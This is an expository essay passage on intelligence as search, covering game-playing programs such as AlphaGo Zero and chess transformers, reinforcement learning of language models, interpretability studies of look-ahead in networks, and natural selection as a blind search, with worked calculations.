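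Soar, a general problem-solving program that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s, learned by a related method called chunking. When its rules did not determine what to do next, Soar made that decision a subgoal and searched for an answer. It then traced which features of the situation the answer had depended on, and stored a rule that would give the same answer without a search whenever those features recurred. Because the rule depended only on those features, it could also apply to situations Soar had not encountered. Soar learned macros for the eight puzzle this way.

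Subgoals can also provide estimates. Korf (1997), in *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, stored the exact number of turns needed to solve parts of the cube. The whole cube needs at least as many turns as any part of it, so if the corners alone need nine turns and the search has only eight left, it can safely abandon that sequence of moves. Korf suggested that the time such a program takes, multiplied by the memory it uses, roughly equals the number of possible arrangements. If so, doubling the memory would halve the search time.

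### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, combined a learned estimate with a learned ranking and improved both by searching. Its developers at DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for every move, which serves as the ranking, and a value between −1 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win), which serves as the estimate.

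In training, the program ran 1,600 simulations before each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts from the current position and follows a path of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update its average for every move on the path. At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move a in position s that has the highest value of

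Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through the move. P is the probability the network gave the move, N is how often the search has tried it, and the total visits are how often the search has tried any move from that position. The constant c controls how much the search explores. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves the network ranks highly or the search has seldom tried.

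Suppose c is 1 and the moves from a position have had 100 tries in total. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 80 tries and an average of 0.3. Move B has a probability of 0.1, two tries and an average of 0.1. A scores 0.3 plus a bonus of 0.07, or 0.37, and B scores 0.1 plus a bonus of 0.33, or 0.43. The search tries B, even though B's average is worse. If that average is still 0.1 after this try, B's bonus drops to 0.25 and its score to 0.35, so the search returns to A. Poor moves get a few tries and good ones get hundreds, so the search narrows gradually and can still switch to a different move.

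The program then trains the network on what the search found, by adjusting its connection strengths, θ, to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

Here v is the value the network predicted and z is the actual result of the game, 1 or −1. π(a) is the share of simulations the search gave each move, and p(a) is the probability the network had given it. The last term, with a small constant k, discourages large connection strengths. If the network gave a move a probability of 10 percent and the search then used 800 of its 1,600 simulations on it, training pushes the probability towards 50 percent. The next search that reaches a similar position explores that move more from the start, so it can search deeper and provide an even better target. Samuel's program improved its estimate in much the same way, by comparing it with the result of looking ahead.

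After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above another wins about three games in four. When it played the move its network ranked highest, without searching, it reached only 3,055. The shortcuts it had learned made its search very effective, but it still needed to search to play at its best.

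Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied the method to other games with a program called AlphaZero. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a champion chess program, examined about 70 million. They played 100 games with a minute for each move, and AlphaZero won 28 and drew the other 72. AlphaZero also beat a champion program at shogi, or Japanese chess, although it needed a separately trained network for each game.

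Counting positions makes AlphaZero look more efficient than it was, because its large neural network needed far more arithmetic to evaluate a position than Stockfish's formula did. The count also leaves out training. AlphaZero took four hours to overtake Stockfish, while 5,000 specialised chips generated its practice games. That adds 20,000 chip-hours of search, spread over all the games it would later play. The contrast between the two programs no longer holds, since Stockfish began using a small neural network to evaluate positions in 2020 and still searches millions of positions a second.

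### Does training narrow what a language model can solve?

Developers train language models in a related way, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model to solve new problems or only helps it more quickly find solutions it could already produce.

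Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters (connection strengths), and the problems covered mathematics, programming and reasoning about pictures. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percent more problems than the trained one within 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 percent on the training problems, while success within 256 attempts steadily fell.

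Two imaginary problems show how training can raise a model's average success rate per attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Before training, the model solves the first problem in 30 percent of attempts and the second in 2 percent. After training, it solves the first in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate per attempt rises from 16 to 45 percent. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve the first and would have a 92 percent chance of solving the second, while the trained model can solve only the first.

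A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest questions that the models had answered correctly in one set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of the 25 that the original model had answered, at least one solution was properly reasoned. The programming results followed the same pattern, and passing a set of software tests by guessing is very hard. Yue and colleagues have weaker evidence for their further claim that the trained models' reasoning already exists in the original ones. The original model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

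*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that training a model to maximise its average reward can concentrate most of its probability on a single output. Suppose that, on a certain type of question, one answer is right 60 percent of the time and another is right 40 percent of the time, and the model can't tell which case it faces. If it always gives the first answer, it is right 60 percent of the time. If it gives the first answer 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, it is right only 52 percent of the time, so training favours always giving the first. But if the model gets ten attempts and only one has to be right, always giving the first answer still succeeds 60 percent of the time, while mixing the two almost always succeeds.

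Rare solutions also seldom appear in training. *F-GRPO* (2026) analyses the usual training setup, in which the model makes a fixed number of attempts at each problem and the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. If a model uses one correct method in 30 percent of its attempts and another in 2 percent, a group of eight attempts will include the common method 94 percent of the time and the rare one only 15 percent. Training then mostly strengthens the common method, and because the probabilities must add up to one, the rare method tends to become less likely. This matters because the common method may fail on some harder problem that the rare one would solve.

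*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (July 2026) sorts problems by how often the original model solves them. It attributes the loss to "boundary" problems like these, which the original model can solve if it tries often enough but usually gets wrong. Training can commit the model to a wrong approach on them. Lack of variety alone does not seem to explain the loss. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output as varied as the original's, it solved somewhat more problems than before but still fewer than the original.

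Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and programming. The trained model generally did better than the original, whether the models had few attempts at each problem or many. It also solved some problems that the original never solved, however many attempts it was given. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. On some mathematics problems that the original already handled well, training lowered the chance of finding a correct answer within many attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

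The two sets of results are compatible if longer and more varied training can extend a model's range on unfamiliar problems but tends to narrow it on familiar ones. It is also hard to tell a new solution from one the model could already find, but only rarely. A model with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt would fail all of 256 attempts about once in 13 cases, so repeated failure does not prove that the model could not have found a solution.

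*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers an explanation for the failures of standard training. If every attempt at a problem fails, the reward gives the model nothing to learn from, and this is most likely to happen on the problems that most require a new approach. The paper proposes ordering the problems for the model, much as Rosa and Feyereisl wanted a teacher to do. A model can also get solutions that its own search would seldom find by learning from a stronger model, and Yue and colleagues found that a model trained this way could solve more problems.

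If intelligence is efficient search, a model may gain a lot from training even if it learns nothing new. When its success rate on a problem rises from 1 to 50 percent, it needs two attempts on average instead of 100. Whether this makes up for the problems it can no longer solve depends on how it is used. The trained model is better for someone who wants one answer and can't check it, but the original might be better for a mathematician with a program that checks proofs and enough money for thousands of attempts.

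### Shortcuts that cost more than they save

Consulting a shortcut takes time too. Samuel found that searching through stored positions could easily take too long, so he had the program delete any that grew too old. A position's age rose at regular intervals and halved whenever the program used the position. Samuel reported that this worked very well.

In 1988, the computer scientist Steven Minton gave a general account of the difficulty, now called the utility problem. He was working on PRODIGY, a planning program that learned rules from its own successes and failures. The value of a rule, averaged over all the occasions on which the program considers it, is

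utility = (average saving × how often the rule applies) − average cost of checking it

A learned rule slows a program down if checking whether it applies takes longer than the time it saves on average. For example, a rule that saves two seconds but applies on only one occasion in 100 saves an average of 0.02 seconds. If it takes 0.05 seconds to check, a program with a thousand such rules would be faster without them. Minton had PRODIGY estimate the utility of its rules and discard those that took more time than they saved.

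Macros can also slow the search if the solver treats them as extra moves. Like the library of routines added to Levin search, they add options at each step, which makes the search longer unless they shorten the solution enough to compensate. Korf's table avoids this problem because it specifies exactly one macro for each situation.

Practice can also make people miss an easier solution. In the best-known example, described in 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out a quantity of water using three jars. With jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, one can get 100 by filling the second jar, then pouring from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. The same method solved several more problems. People were then asked to get 20 units with jars of 23, 49 and 3. The old method works, but it's much simpler to fill the first jar and pour from it to fill the third.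 Most people who had practised the long method kept using it, while people who had not practised usually found the short one.

Using a familiar method is often sensible, since a few extra pourings may take less effort than looking for an alternative. The harm is clearer in another of Luchins's problems, in which the jars hold 28, 76 and 3 and the target is 25. The practised method gives 42, while the short one, 28 − 3, gives the right answer. Many people who had practised could not solve this problem at all. They missed a solution that a beginner would see because they were following a rule that had worked every time before.

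### Why a searcher has to keep exploring

When a shortcut excludes an option, it also keeps the searcher from finding out that excluding it was a mistake. If a chess program examines only the three moves it ranks highest, it may never discover that the fourth was better. Samuel's program faced a similar danger when adjusting its weights, because it could settle on a set that no small change would improve even though a very different set would be much better. Samuel had it play against a version of itself whose weights stayed fixed during each game. After the program had lost to this opponent, or fallen behind it, three times, it set its largest adjustable weight to zero and started learning again from there.

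During training, AlphaGo Zero explored by adding random noise to its ranking of moves. For the current position, the selection formula used a probability that was 75 percent the network's own and 25 percent noise. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.001. Without noise, if the move is still untried after almost 1,600 simulations and c is 1, its bonus is only 0.04, which may never be enough for the search to choose it. If the noise gives the move 0.4, its probability rises to about 0.1 and its bonus to about 4. Since evaluations run only from −1 to 1, the search is bound to try it. The search can drop the move after a few simulations if the results are bad, but if the move is good, it changes the ranking for every later game.

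Learning from experts can narrow a search too. Silver and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the moves of strong human Go players. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of starting to learn. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners of the board, and later preferred some previously unknown variations.

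Exploring also takes time, and how much is worthwhile depends on what else is available. *Exploration versus exploitation in space, mind, and society* (Hills, Todd and colleagues, 2015) describes a rule from studies of foraging animals. An animal should leave a patch when its rate of finding food there drops to the average for the whole environment, including travel time. Suppose a berry bush yields 10 berries in the first minute, then 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the next bush is four minutes' walk away. Staying four minutes gives 28 berries in eight minutes, including the walk, or 3.5 a minute, which is better than leaving earlier or later. If the walk took only one minute, it would be best to leave after two or three.

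The rule assumes that the animal knows the average, but a searcher on a new problem doesn't know it. Hills and colleagues report evidence that people carry expectations from one search to another, even when the two have little in common. In one experiment, people looked for hidden targets on a computer screen and then tried to make words from sets of letters. Those who had found the targets in clusters spent longer on each set of letters than those who had found them scattered.

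## When stored answers take the place of search

As a chess player's shortcuts improve, she needs to search less. A beginner may compare a dozen moves before finding a checkmate that a grandmaster sees at once. If the grandmaster considers only one move, it seems odd to say that her intelligence is skill at search, because she hardly searched.

K, the measure that compares a search with a blind one, doesn't have this problem. If a blind search would have to examine 1.8 billion lines of play to find the move and the expert examines one, her K is about 9.3, higher than that of anyone who examines more. But a person who read the move in a book would also have a K of 9.3, so the definition has to include some way to distinguish the two. Chess programs that don't look ahead are a good case to study for this purpose.

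### Chess without looking ahead

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how far training could replace search in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They collected the positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. The chess engine Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after it, which produced 15.3 billion scores. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict these scores. To choose a move, their program used the network to score each legal move once and played the one with the highest score. The program still compared all the legal moves, usually about 30, but it never worked through the opponent's replies.

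The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues considered grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was 2299. Stockfish reached 2713 with the same time limits it had used to produce the scores. With a rating gap of 414, the stronger side takes about 92 percent of the points. To explain the network's lower rating against programs, Ruoss and colleagues suggested that people tend to resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

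Some of the failures came from having no plan. When several moves seemed certain to win, the network might start one winning manoeuvre, switch to another on the next turn, and end up with a draw. Samuel's checkers program had the same trouble with two kings against one. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by using Stockfish to choose among the top moves in such positions, so search contributed slightly to the grandmaster rating. The network's input also left out earlier positions in the game, so it couldn't detect when a move would cause a draw by repeating a position for the third time.

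The network had learned to estimate scores for new positions rather than simply memorising its answers. It had about one parameter for every 57 scores, so it could hardly have stored them one by one. It also solved 95.4 percent of a set of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.3 percent of the positions in the set had appeared in its training data.

Stockfish had already done most of the search behind those estimates. Scoring the moves at 50 milliseconds each took 8,864 days of computing, or about 24 years on a single processor. Training the network took further search. Searching during the game still helped. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, the ranking network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, was rated 2292 when it played its top move and 2858 when it guided a search of 400 simulations. Leela's developers have since built stronger networks. In *Mastering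 Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team (2024) noted that they were optimising for playing strength, whereas Ruoss and colleagues were trying to compress a search program into a network.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A program that runs no search may still contain a network that does something like search internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela's ranking network for this, with the outer search switched off. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates them through 15 layers.

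In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White begins by sacrificing a knight on the square g6. Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the rook hasn't moved yet. To test this, they ran the network on a slightly altered version of the board and copied its internal numbers for a single square into its calculation for the original board. In the tenth layer, replacing the numbers for the square where the player's second move would land reduced the network's confidence in the right first move by an average equivalent to a fall from 50 to 13 percent. Among the squares not directly involved, even the most influential one in each puzzle had a much smaller effect, equivalent on average to a fall from 50 to 37 percent.

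They also found a connection that carries information from the later square back to the earlier one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this connection to zero, one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, reduced the network's confidence by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 18 percent. They then trained a small program to identify the square of the player's next move from the network's numbers. Its accuracy was 92 percent, compared with 15 percent on a network with random connection strengths.

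This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions. But Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not, and they followed only the best line of play in each. They didn't test whether the network compares different lines, as a search would. Later work suggests that it may. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves, though this varies a lot with the position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer Leela network handles different candidate moves along largely separate pathways.

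The network doesn't always play the move its look-ahead finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move it would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first after an earlier layer but not at the end, usually because a quieter move replaced it. The tests that Jenner and colleagues had used showed the network was still looking ahead in these puzzles. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers favoured safe play.

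Sandmann and colleagues then adjusted the numbers in a late layer so that the opponent's threats counted for less, and the network solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, although it failed 129 that it had solved before. Its preference for safe moves had misled it much as practice misled the people who worked on Luchins's water jar problems. An outer search largely corrects this. When they ran Leela's training search on the same puzzles, an average of 93 percent of its visits went to the right move.

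### A network that makes plans

The evidence for an internal search is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without being given a planning procedure or a model of what its moves would do.

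Bush and colleagues could tell from the network's activity where it would walk and which way it would push each box. They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. When they added a pattern meaning "never step here" to the squares on the short route, and a pattern for the first step of the long one, the network took the long route in up to 98.8 percent of trials. Random patterns of similar strength had this effect in about 30 percent. Making the network wait five turns before moving also improved its plans, as expected if it used the time to search.

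*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a similar network does this. The network starts a path at each box and another at each target, and extends both one square at a time. If a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another path grow instead. When the researchers repeatedly cleared the network's memory of its paths, its success rate fell by 57.6 percent. Clearing the rest of its memory lowered the rate by only 10.5 percent. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 board after the researchers strengthened the connections that extend paths by a factor of 1.4.

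This network searches by almost any definition, since it generates routes, tests them against the walls and revises the ones that fail. It can search longer on harder puzzles because it runs the same layers repeatedly. Leela's ranking network has 15 layers for every position, however hard, which limits how much it could search internally.

### Does training favour an inner search?

These networks play two games, both of which reward looking ahead. People disagree about whether training tends to produce an inner search more generally. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2022), argued that it does when the problems are varied enough. He defined general-purpose search as a process that takes any problem from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it.

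He thought many people doubted this because they pictured search as listing complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, which is very slow. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store instead looks for a gap in her calendar, because time is scarce, and then picks a shop near wherever she will be. Checking the calendar first would also help her plan a holiday or a meeting, so the same shortcut serves many goals. One general way to find such shortcuts is to ignore most of a problem's constraints and solve what is left. Ignoring the walls of a maze, for example, suggests trying the paths that lead straight towards the exit.

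Wentworth gave two main reasons why training should favour a search that can take on new goals. The first is that the search can use itself to solve parts of a larger problem. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. The second is that one reusable procedure takes up less of a network than separate answers to thousands of problems. If a method needs few of the network's parameters, the others can take almost any values, so training can arrive at it in more ways.

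Ivan Vendrov, who had previously argued that training does not select for inner search, replied that the argument from general methods for finding shortcuts was strong and had substantially changed his mind. He still rejected the argument from compactness. If training favoured methods that use few parameters, he said, people should be able to shrink a language model such as GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but performance dropped dramatically once models were shrunk below about half. Lucius Bushnaq answered that even a halving would leave a great deal free to vary. Vendrov also thought that the argument from reuse applied only to networks that run the same layers repeatedly. The experiments fit this fairly well, since the Sokoban network, the clearest case of inner search, is of this kind, but Leela shows that other networks can also learn to look ahead to some extent.

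Oliver Sourbut objected that Wentworth's definition covers too much. His example is a formula for fitting a straight line to any set of measurements, which returns the best answer to any problem in a wide class without considering alternatives. Sourbut would call the formula a very good shortcut and keep the word "search" for processes that weigh proposals. He seems right, and his example shows that a general problem solver need not search if somebody has found a good enough formula.

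Other critics doubt that search explains much of human success. They think people outdo other animals mainly because language and imitation let them accumulate knowledge over generations, and that individuals are not especially good at working things out. A cook following a recipe does rely on answers from other people, but somebody had to find those answers first, and people designed steam engines far too quickly for natural selection to have given them the right instincts. Turing's idea of a cultural search allows for both copying and discovery. Nobody has measured how much each contributes, and a community could make great progress even if very few of its members discovered anything.

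### A memorised opening and an unfamiliar position

Suppose a beginner has memorised the first 12 moves of a chess opening from a book, and a grandmaster has worked out the same moves through years of analysis. Both can now play them without having to think. They then play Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, so the memorised moves are useless.

We can separate the two players by counting the search each did while learning. This gives the grandmaster credit for the opening and the beginner almost none. It would also give AlphaZero's network, which learned from its own searches, more credit than the network that learned from Stockfish's scores, even if they chose the same moves. This is reasonable if we want to know who discovered the moves, but it doesn't help much with the shuffled position, because years spent analysing one opening might not have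 taught the grandmaster anything that applies there.

A stricter rule would require search at the time of use. Neither player would then show any intelligence in the opening, which is plausible. But if the grandmaster sees a good move at once in the shuffled position while the beginner compares ten bad ones, only the beginner would show intelligence. Newell and Simon had already rejected this when they said that the amount of search does not measure intelligence. The rule would also make our judgment of Leela's network depend on whether researchers find search inside it, although its moves would be the same either way.

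The third approach is to judge players by how well they do on new problems and how much effort they need. We then learn nothing from the opening, because both players know it by heart, but we see the difference between them immediately in the shuffled position. The grandmaster's quick choice counts in her favour, because her earlier searching gave her shortcuts that work in positions she has never seen.

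Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a network much like that of Ruoss and colleagues on Chess960 starting positions, although it had trained only on ordinary chess. It chose a legal move 96 percent of the time, and 52 percent of its choices were among Stockfish's top three. Choosing at random from the roughly 20 legal moves would give a top-three move only about 15 percent of the time. In complete games, though, the network was weaker than programs that search.

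The network did much worse on boards that no normal game would produce, with up to 15 white knights. It still made legal moves 90 percent of the time, but only 14 percent of its choices were among Stockfish's top ten. These boards probably allow 60 or 70 legal moves on average, so moves chosen at random would be in the top ten about as often. White has so many winning moves on these boards that disagreeing with Stockfish isn't always a mistake, but the result suggests that what the network had learned about how the pieces move applied to unfamiliar boards much better than what it had learned about how to win.

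Performance on new problems therefore seems the best of the three tests, since an expert who barely needs to search can still pass it. But an impossibly large lookup table could pass too, and the tester has to know which problems are new. About 15 percent of the ordinary test positions that Ruoss and colleagues used were also in the training data, mostly from the first few moves of a game. They could count the duplicates because they had the complete training data, but there is no complete record of the positions a grandmaster has seen.

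## Natural selection as a search without foresight

Natural selection can't reject a harmful mutation in advance, the way a chess grandmaster can reject a bad move without playing it. A mutation has to occur in a living organism before selection can test it, and the test is how many offspring its carriers leave. Biologists can calculate roughly how long this test takes and how often a useful mutation is lost.

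### The path of one mutation

*Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of a mutation that appears in one member of a population of 100,000, where each member has a single copy of the gene. Carriers leave on average 1.03 times as many offspring as the others. The mutation has about a 6 percent chance of spreading to the whole population, which biologists call fixation. If it does, this takes about 768 generations.

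The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out the chance in 1927:

probability of fixation ≈ 2s

Here s is the advantage, 0.03. Most useful mutations disappear because the number of offspring depends heavily on luck. If carriers leave 1.03 offspring on average and the number varies at random, the first carrier has a 36 percent chance of leaving none. Let u be the probability that one carrier's line survives indefinitely. The line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring do, which gives

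1 − u = e^(−(1 + s)u)

For small s, the solution is close to 2s, and for s = 0.03 it is 5.8 percent. The formula assumes a large population of fixed size and a small, constant advantage. A mutation with no effect would have a one in 100,000 chance of spreading. The advantage makes this one almost 6,000 times as likely to spread, but it still usually disappears.

The time comes from another formula, in which N is the size of the population:

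generations to fixation ≈ 2 ln(N) ÷ s

The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 3 percent each generation. It starts at about 1 to 100,000 and has to reach about 100,000 to 1. Half of the 768 generations pass before half the population carries the mutation. The formula applies when everyone competes with everyone else, and a population scattered over many valleys would take longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of N, a population five times as large needs only 875 generations.

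In this example, waiting for the mutation takes much longer than spreading it. If copying produces one error per 100 million DNA letters, a given letter changes somewhere in the population about once in 1,000 generations. The mutation has a 6 percent chance of spreading each time it arises, so it has to arise about 17 times on average, which takes about 17,000 generations. By contrast, a factory owner who found a way to make cars 3 percent more cheaply would normally adopt it the first time.

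### Why most changes do not help

In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher used geometry to explain why a random change is unlikely to help a complicated organism. He treated each of the organism's n traits as a dimension, so that the organism is a point in space and the best combination of traits is another point a distance z away. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and it helps if the organism ends up closer to the best point.

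With one trait, half of all small changes help, because there are only two directions. With more traits, most directions are nearly sideways, and a step sideways increases the distance slightly. For large n, the chance that a mutation helps is about

1 − Φ(r√n ÷ 2z)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The table gives the chance for a mutation that covers a fifth of the distance to the best point and for one that covers a fiftieth.

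| Number of traits | Step of one fifth | Step of one fiftieth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 45% | 49.5% |
| 100 | 16% | 46% |
| 400 | 2.3% | 42% |
| 2,500 | under 1 in 3 million | 31% |

Fisher concluded that evolution proceeds mainly by very small changes. The geneticist Motoo Kimura later pointed out that Fisher had left out the risk that a helpful change is lost by chance. A tiny improvement has a tiny s, so by Haldane's formula it almost always disappears. Medium-sized changes contribute most because they help fairly often and are large enough to have some chance of spreading.

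The model probably underestimates how often mutations benefit complicated organisms, because it assumes that every mutation changes every trait. Wang, Liao and Zhang (2010), in *Genomic Patterns of Pleiotropy and the Evolution of Complexity*, examined mutants of yeast, worms and mice and found that a typical gene affects only a small fraction of the measured traits. A mutation that changes five traits out of 2,500 is much more likely to be beneficial than the last row suggests.

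### How much information selection can add

Kimura proposed in 1961 that selection adds information to the genes of a population, and measured this information by how improbable those genes would be without selection. His measure is close to Yudkowsky's optimisation power. Yudkowsky argued that a population that doubles each generation and loses half its members to selection gains at most one bit per generation.

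The British researcher Robert Worden derived a similar limit in 1995 and defended it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022). If each pair has n offspring on average, the limit is log2(n/2) bits per generation for the whole species. Four offspring allow one bit, and 16 allow three. One bit is enough to change an even mixture of blue and brown eyes into all blue. The limit applies to the total across all the traits that selection improves, including the immune system and the brain.

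The physicist David MacKay obtained a much higher figure in 1999. In his model, each organism has G genetic settings that can be good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and only the fitter half survives. The population gains about one good setting per generation without sex and on the order of √G with it.

If G is 100 million and the settings start out random, the number of good ones varies between organisms with a standard deviation of 5,000. Keeping the better half raises the average by about 4,000. Without sex, the best genome soon takes over, and further progress depends on new mutations. Sex mixes parents' genes, so there is always a wide range of offspring to select from, and one child can inherit good settings from both parents.

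Worden called it absurd to add up the settings, because a chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if a single enzyme fails. Fitness is then more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. This objection is weaker than it looks, because selection in MacKay's model depends only on how organisms rank, and multiplying positive factors ranks them in the same order as adding their logarithms. Adding becomes a real problem when a setting is good only in combination with others. Worden also objected that good versions of genes are rare and must first be discovered. This seems right, since half the settings in MacKay's starting population are already good and selection only has to collect them.

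In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky combined a limit of one bit per generation with an error rate of one in 100 million letters and concluded that the human genome could hold at most 25 megabytes of meaningful information. He reasoned that removing each harmful mutation requires one death. His own simulation did not support this, and he learned from the failure how much sexual reproduction matters. He added a warning to the essay.

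Yudkowsky's later summary, *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, explains the mistake. Organisms with many harmful mutations are more likely to die, so one death can remove several harmful mutations. If the average organism carries 10,000 of these mutations and mating is random, the number varies by around 100 between organisms, and eliminating the worse half of the population lowers the average by about 100. With such perfect selection, halving the mutation rate would let a genome maintain four times as much information.

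Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They measured information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of the possible outcomes from what they would be without it. For the mutation with a 3 percent advantage, selection raises the chance of fixation from one in 100,000 to about 6 percent, which is about two thirds of a bit by their formula. If selection made fixation certain, the information would be almost 17 bits.

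The most a population can gain in a generation is

k × N × C

where N is its size, C measures how much its members differ in fitness, and k is 1 without sex and 2 if selection acts on both parents. This can be N times as high as the early limits, but a population can approach it only when selection on each gene is weak. Strong selection spends much of its effort on making a gene spread faster, which adds nothing to the final result.

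Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of only 40 with 1,000 genes, each of which had a version that gave a 1 percent advantage. The better version of any one gene was present only about two thirds of the time, so each gene held less than a tenth of a bit of information, but all the genes together held 88 bits.

By this limit, selection could in principle add 600 million bits to the human genome, a tenth of its capacity, in about a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubted that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and its direction may have changed. One bit per generation is therefore a reasonable estimate only under some conditions, and nobody knows the actual rate for any species.

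### Do mutations arise because they are needed?

These calculations assume that a mutation is no more likely to occur when it would be useful. Luria and Delbrück (1943) tested this in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*. When bacteria are spread on a plate covered with a virus, a few survive and have resistant descendants. Either the virus made these cells resistant, or they had mutated before they were exposed to it.

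Luria and Delbrück grew many small cultures, each from a few cells, and then exposed them all to the virus. If the virus caused resistance, every cell would have the same small chance of becoming resistant, and the cultures would have similar numbers of survivors, with a variance about equal to the mean. If the mutations arose before exposure, the numbers would vary far more, because a cell that mutated early would have many resistant descendants by the time the virus arrived.

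In one experiment with 20 cultures, 11 had no survivors, while one had 107 and another had 64. The mean was about 11, and the variance was more than 60 times the mean. If resistance had been a response to the virus, only about one culture in 85,000 would have had no survivors. Several samples from a single culture differed about as much as chance would predict, so the variation between cultures did not come from the way Luria and Delbrück counted.

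This is excellent evidence that the resistant cells had mutated before resistance was useful to them. It can't rule out that bacteria sometimes respond to a need, because the virus killed ordinary cells too quickly for them to respond. John Cairns and colleagues pointed this out in 1988 and reported that starving bacteria seemed to acquire the particular mutations that would let them eat the sugar around them. Later experiments found that such bacteria also acquired mutations in genes unrelated to the sugar, which suggests that starvation raises the mutation rate generally.

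A newer dispute concerns where mutations occur. In *Mutation Bias Reflects Natural Selection in Arabidopsis thaliana*, Monroe and colleagues (2022) studied new mutations in a small plant of the mustard family. They reported that mutations were half as common inside genes as outside them, and a third as common in essential genes. They linked the pattern to chemical marks and other physical features of the DNA, and suggested that the plant had evolved better protection where mutations do the most harm.

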